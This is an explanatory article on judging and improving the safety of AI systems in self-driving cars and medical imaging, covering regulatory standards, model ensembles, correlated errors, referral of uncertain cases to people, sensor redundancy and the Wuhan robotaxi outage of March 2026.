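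Holding a self-driving car to the standard of a careful human driver means judging its behaviour in a particular situation. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph and hit the child at under 6 mph. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But a careful driver near a school might have been going more slowly before the child appeared. A model that starts when the child comes into view accounts for the driver's reactions but not for that earlier caution.

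Most people can understand this standard, and a court can apply it to a single crash. It works less well for mistakes no careful person would make, such as dragging somebody after a collision, because there is no human error rate to compare them with. It could also excuse a machine for a crash that a person couldn't have avoided but better sensors could have prevented.

### What the rules require

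Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They must also aim for better road safety overall, which is a form of positive risk balance.

UN Regulation No. 157 prohibits automated lane-keeping systems from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. A broader draft regulation for automated driving systems, which a UN working party approved in January 2026, also uses a competent and careful driver as its benchmark.

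The United States has no federal rule on how safe an automated driver must be before release. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the general safety standards, and NHTSA can require a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. Federal law is therefore closest to the standard of no unreasonable risk, applied mostly after the cars are on the road. States may add their own conditions, as California does through its permits.

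NHTSA's data suit that approach better than they do positive risk balance. Companies must report crashes, which can reveal a defect, but not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. The IIHS study covers only Waymo's rate because only Waymo published enough mileage data. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones.

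## Combining models and handing over uncertain cases

A developer can sometimes reduce rare large errors without giving up average performance. The developer can combine several models, let a model pass uncertain cases to a person, or build a car with separate sensing systems that check one another. These methods require more computing power or staff time, or cause extra false alarms, and they help much less when the models make the same mistakes.

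### Averaging several models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one. In the simplest kind, the developer trains one network design several times from different random starting points and averages the results. Suppose each of k models has errors with variance σ² over cases, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. Then

variance of the average's error over cases = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

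The second term shrinks as the developer adds models, but the shared part, ρσ², does not. If ρ is 0.5, four models lower the variance to 0.63σ² and 16 lower it to 0.53σ², but even a thousand can't lower it below 0.5σ². Whatever ρ is, four models give 75% of the possible reduction and ten give 90%. The same arithmetic applies to correlated harm across the users of one model, with patients in place of models.

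Averaging models' predictions rarely worsens mean performance. For squared error, the ensemble's loss on a case can't exceed the mean of its members' losses on that case. The best member may still do better than the ensemble, but the developer usually can't tell beforehand which one it will be.

Petrov, Malik and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Ensembles Are Robust to Occasional Catastrophic Failures of Individual DNNs*, tested whether ensembles prevent severe errors in outlining organs on CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images). For each of 21 organs, they trained 8 to 16 copies of the same network and averaged the copies' outlines. The test scans came from a separate clinical trial, with 37 to 78 scans per organ. A model's result counted as a catastrophic failure if any of four measures put it among the worst 5% for that organ. At least one model failed this way on about 12% of the scans.

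| Measure | Average improvement over a single model | Share of those scans on which the ensemble avoided the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Dice loss | 12% | 83% |
| Error in the organ's volume | 6% | 68% |
| Mean distance between the outlines | 17% | 90% |
| Largest distance between the outlines | 86% | 100% |

The 86% overstates the average improvement, because it is the slope of a line the researchers fitted across organs. The largest distance, averaged over the 21 organs, fell by about 65%, which is still far more than the improvement in Dice loss.

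A large distance often comes from a stray patch that one model marks far from the organ. The ensemble keeps a point only if the models' average probability for it reaches 35%, so it drops a patch that only one of 16 models marks. Even with four models, a patch needs support from at least two. This may be why four models prevented the worst failures almost as well as 16 did.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for these failures, because it covers the worst 5% of single-model results on each measure, however good the models are. The ensembles failed on roughly 2% of scans by Dice score (17% of the 12%) but nearly 4% by volume. They therefore helped little with volume errors, probably because the models tended to misjudge the same organs.

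The hospital also has to run several networks on every scan. Petrov and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a single network to imitate the ensemble, but its worst outlines were no better than an ordinary network's. Averaging one network's weights over the last stage of training didn't prevent the failures either. The ensemble's benefit seems to require separate training runs.

An ensemble doesn't always have the mildest tail, as team fisensee's entry in the surgical instrument challenge showed.

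### Mistakes that separately trained models share

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how often networks make errors on the same images, using small pictures of handwritten characters and everyday objects.

| What differed between the networks | Correlation between their errors |
|---|---|
| Random starting point, with or without a different design | 0.71 to 0.74 |
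| Training images | 0.57 to 0.66 |
| Viewing angle, with each network receiving the same digit from a different side | about 0.25 |

With correlations of this size, the networks are often wrong on the same letters. If five networks each misread 9% of letters and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about six letters in a million. In the experiment, all five were wrong on about 4% of letters.

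The researchers then penalised pairs of networks during training for making the same mistake. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very heavy penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from 91% to 72%. The networks then made about three times as many errors, too many for the greater independence to be useful.

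The networks' errors were most correlated where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by the pair's combined uncertainty. The correlation was about 1.0 in the most confident group, so if one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. It was between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least confident group. Some of the confident errors may come from wrong reference labels. But if the pattern also holds for scans and street scenes, an ensemble helps least against confident mistakes.

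### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A model that can abstain gives an answer only when its confidence is above some level, and otherwise passes the case to a person. A risk–coverage curve plots the model's error rate on the cases it keeps (risk) against the share of cases it keeps (coverage). To draw the curve, testers sort the cases by confidence and calculate the error rate for the most confident 10%, the most confident 20% and so on. In the invented example below, a detector reads 1,000 scans and makes 50 errors.

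| Detector's confidence | Scans | Errors | Coverage if the clinic keeps this band and those above it | Error rate on the scans kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 250 | 14 | 85% | 2.4% |
| Below 0.80 | 150 | 30 | 100% | 5.0% |

Referring the 150 least certain scans cuts the error rate on the rest to 2.4%. But the 150 patients still need a diagnosis, and the clinic has to count the errors in those too:

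total error rate = coverage × model's error rate on kept cases + (1 − coverage) × reader's error rate on referred cases

The referred scans are probably difficult for people as well. If radiologists misread 10% of them, the total is 35 errors, or 3.5%. If they misread 20%, the total is 50 again, and the clinic has paid for 150 extra readings without reducing errors. Referring the middle band as well would reduce errors only if radiologists misread fewer than 14 of its 250 scans. A developer who reports only the error rate on the kept cases can make almost any model look safe by referring the difficult ones to people.

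A clinic mainly concerned about missed disease can limit its extra checks to uncertain "healthy" results. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, tested this on stored retinal photographs from people with diabetes. A specialist checks every photograph that an ensemble classifies as diseased and the most uncertain of those it classifies as healthy. They report that this greatly reduced missed disease with a modest amount of extra checking.

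They compared two measures of uncertainty: how close the models' average score was to the alarm threshold, and how much the models' scores for the same photograph varied. The variance can be misleading because it is zero when every model gives a score of 0.5, even though the answer is then very uncertain. Closeness to the threshold worked better both in theory and in the tests.

The MASAI trial tested a related arrangement on real patients. Its detector sorted the women by their risk of cancer, not by its own uncertainty, and a person still read every mammogram.

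### A threshold chosen after seeing the errors

In *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, Ocak and Çatak (2026) trained a network to label bone X-rays as normal, benign or malignant. It labeled 96% of 3,746 images correctly. Of the 342 malignant lesions, it labeled 37 as benign and one as normal.

The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, each time splitting the images into five parts and testing on one part at a time. For each seed, they took the part with the best results and inspected the five malignant lesions that the network had got wrong with the highest confidence. All 15 errors had a confidence of 0.76 or less. A radiologist who reviewed every image below 0.80 would have seen all 15, along with any less confident errors in the same three parts.

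This is weak support for a threshold of 0.80, because the researchers chose it after looking at the same 15 errors. They acknowledge that they did not derive it formally and that inspecting only the best parts may be optimistic. Even if those parts were typical, finding none of the 15 errors above the threshold is compatible with up to 18% of such errors lying above it. Also, six of the 15 were malignant lesions that the network called normal, but the main results list only four such errors over all the data and all three seeds, so the 15 may come from a different version of the model.

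The rule might also refer most of the images to radiologists. The network's confidence was only 0.64 to 0.71 for the correct malignant answers that Ocak and Çatak show as examples, so the rule would refer those too. Over all images, the network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. If nearly all of that gap was underconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.70, and radiologists would still have to read most of the X-rays.

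Correcting the network's underconfidence would make the 0.80 review threshold useless. In a trial on one part of the data, the researchers rescaled the network's outputs and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about two points. The same rescaling would raise the error's confidence from 0.76 to at least 0.97, so a review of cases below 0.80 would miss it. After any such change, a hospital would have to choose a new threshold based on cases that were not used to make the change.

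The low number of malignant lesions classified as normal also depended on experts, who had drawn a box around each lesion. The researchers cropped the images to those boxes, so the network did not have to find the lesions itself. When it received whole images, it classified 21 of the 342 malignant lesions as normal.

### Errors made with high confidence

Abstention can't prevent an error that the model makes with high confidence. In the invented example, six errors remain even after the clinic refers 40% of the scans. Good calibration doesn't remove confident errors either. A model that is right 99% of the time when its confidence is 99% will still make about 300 errors in 30,000 such answers.

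Confident errors are often systematic. A chest X-ray model that has learned to detect collapsed lungs by recognising chest drains may give a very low score to a collapsed lung without one, far outside any range of scores that the clinic reviews. An ensemble won't flag the case if all its members learned the same shortcut, because they will all agree, as the training runs of Lockfisch and colleagues did on some images. A buyer should ask how many severe errors a model made above the referral threshold, and how many severe cases the maker tested it on.

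### Separate sensing systems in a car

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, has argued that redundancy can make a self-driving car extremely reliable without an impossible amount of testing. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set a target of at most one accident from a sensing mistake in a billion hours of driving. Verifying this directly by driving would take more than a billion hours.

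They proposed three sensing subsystems based on different technologies. The car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of them detect a danger. A mistake can be a miss, when the car overlooks a real danger, or a ghost, when it reacts to one that doesn't exist. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with a probability of at most p, then

P(miss or ghost) ≤ 6cp²

The 6 arises because three different pairs of subsystems can fail together, each in two ways. To allow for dependence, c is set so that the chance of two subsystems failing together is at most c times the product of their separate chances. If they are independent, c is 1 and p only has to be about 1 in 77,000 to meet the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that testing each subsystem separately would require about 100,000 examples instead of a billion.

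The saving disappears quickly if the subsystems fail in the same situations. Suppose a car has two subsystems that each fail in one of 10,000 driving situations (10⁻⁴), and the car is in danger only if both fail.

| Share of each channel's failures that come from a common cause | Chance that both fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 times |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | about 900 times |
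| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 times |
| 25% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 times |

If the channels share 5% of their failures, c is 500. If each channel were ten times as reliable but they still shared 5% of their failures, c would rise to 5,000. A developer therefore can't estimate c from frequent minor errors and assume the same value holds for rare ones.

The case for a low c is based on the physics of the sensors, not on measurements. Radar works in bad weather, but metal objects can confuse it. Cameras handle metal objects better but work less well in bad weather. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected the camera to miss objects and the lidar to detect objects that aren't there, so the two would rarely make the same kind of mistake.

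This is plausible for weather but less so for other causes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the sensors that observe a car's surroundings, warns that a calibration fault can misalign the sensors' measurements while each sensor still appears healthy. The combined effects of wear and bad weather can also look like an ordinary cluttered scene, and detectors designed for single faults may miss them.

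Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of c for real car sensors. The nearest evidence is the correlation of about 0.25 between networks that received different views of the same digit. Cameras and radar differ much more than two views of a digit, so their errors may be less correlated, but even a correlation of 0.01 would limit the improvement to about a hundredfold. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies individual objects on which a camera detector and a lidar detector disagree. Such disagreements are easy to collect on the road and useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't reveal objects that both detectors miss.

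Proving that failures are nearly independent takes about as much data as testing the whole car. For the two channels above, showing that the correlation is no higher than 10⁻⁴ would take roughly 270 million cases, compared with 300 million to test the joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸ directly. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that a direct test of a camera-based system would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but if their failures had a correlation of 0.01, the developer would need about 37 billion.

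A developer can reduce the problem a little by ignoring harmless failures. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a sensing failure matters only if it would make the car break its rules for safe driving. If both channels miss a parked car far down a side street, for example, the developer needn't count that failure.

Voting also has a drawback, because if only the radar detects a pedestrian, the other two subsystems outvote it. A car that brakes whenever any subsystem reports a danger would hit fewer people, but it would also brake for every false detection, and other drivers would run into it more often. Redundancy is still worth having, since even a twentyfold reduction in dangerous failures is large, but it can't replace testing the complete car.

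### When a car stops in traffic

A hospital can let a difficult scan wait for a radiologist, usually with little harm beyond the delay, but a moving car needs a fallback within seconds. The usual fallback is to stop, which can itself be hazardous.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system malfunction" and said no one was injured. Some passengers were stuck in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Reuters gave a similar account, which Singh summarises in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to get out in heavy traffic and called the police.

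The cause is still unclear. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's remote servers, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were, and that several rear-end collisions followed. Baidu had not published an explanation by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the column is right, the cars did what their designers intended, and the fallback itself made them fail together. One lost connection made every affected car stop driving at the same moment, when staff could not reach them all. One passenger saw a message on the screen that help would come within five minutes, but nobody came. A power cut in San Francisco had stopped many of Waymo's cars the previous December.

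A car should stop only where stopping is less dangerous than carrying on. If its sensors fail on a quiet street, stopping is usually safer. In the middle lane of a ring road, it may be safer to drive slowly to the edge or the next exit, which requires an onboard backup system that can still steer and detect other vehicles. According to the Chinese column, a draft national standard completed in June would require cars to handle a lost connection with their own systems rather than leave the problem to remote staff. Pulling over isn't always safe either, as the Cruise crash in San Francisco showed.

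The suspension that followed lasted for months. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China began to authorise robotaxis again in July. Baidu's service returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August.

Developers who compare driving models should therefore count the harm from stops as well as from crashes, just as a clinic has to count the errors in referred scans. Otherwise, a model that stops whenever it is uncertain will look safer than it is. Hospitals can face a similar surge of referrals if a new scanner makes a detector uncertain about most images, but their staff usually have hours or days to review them.
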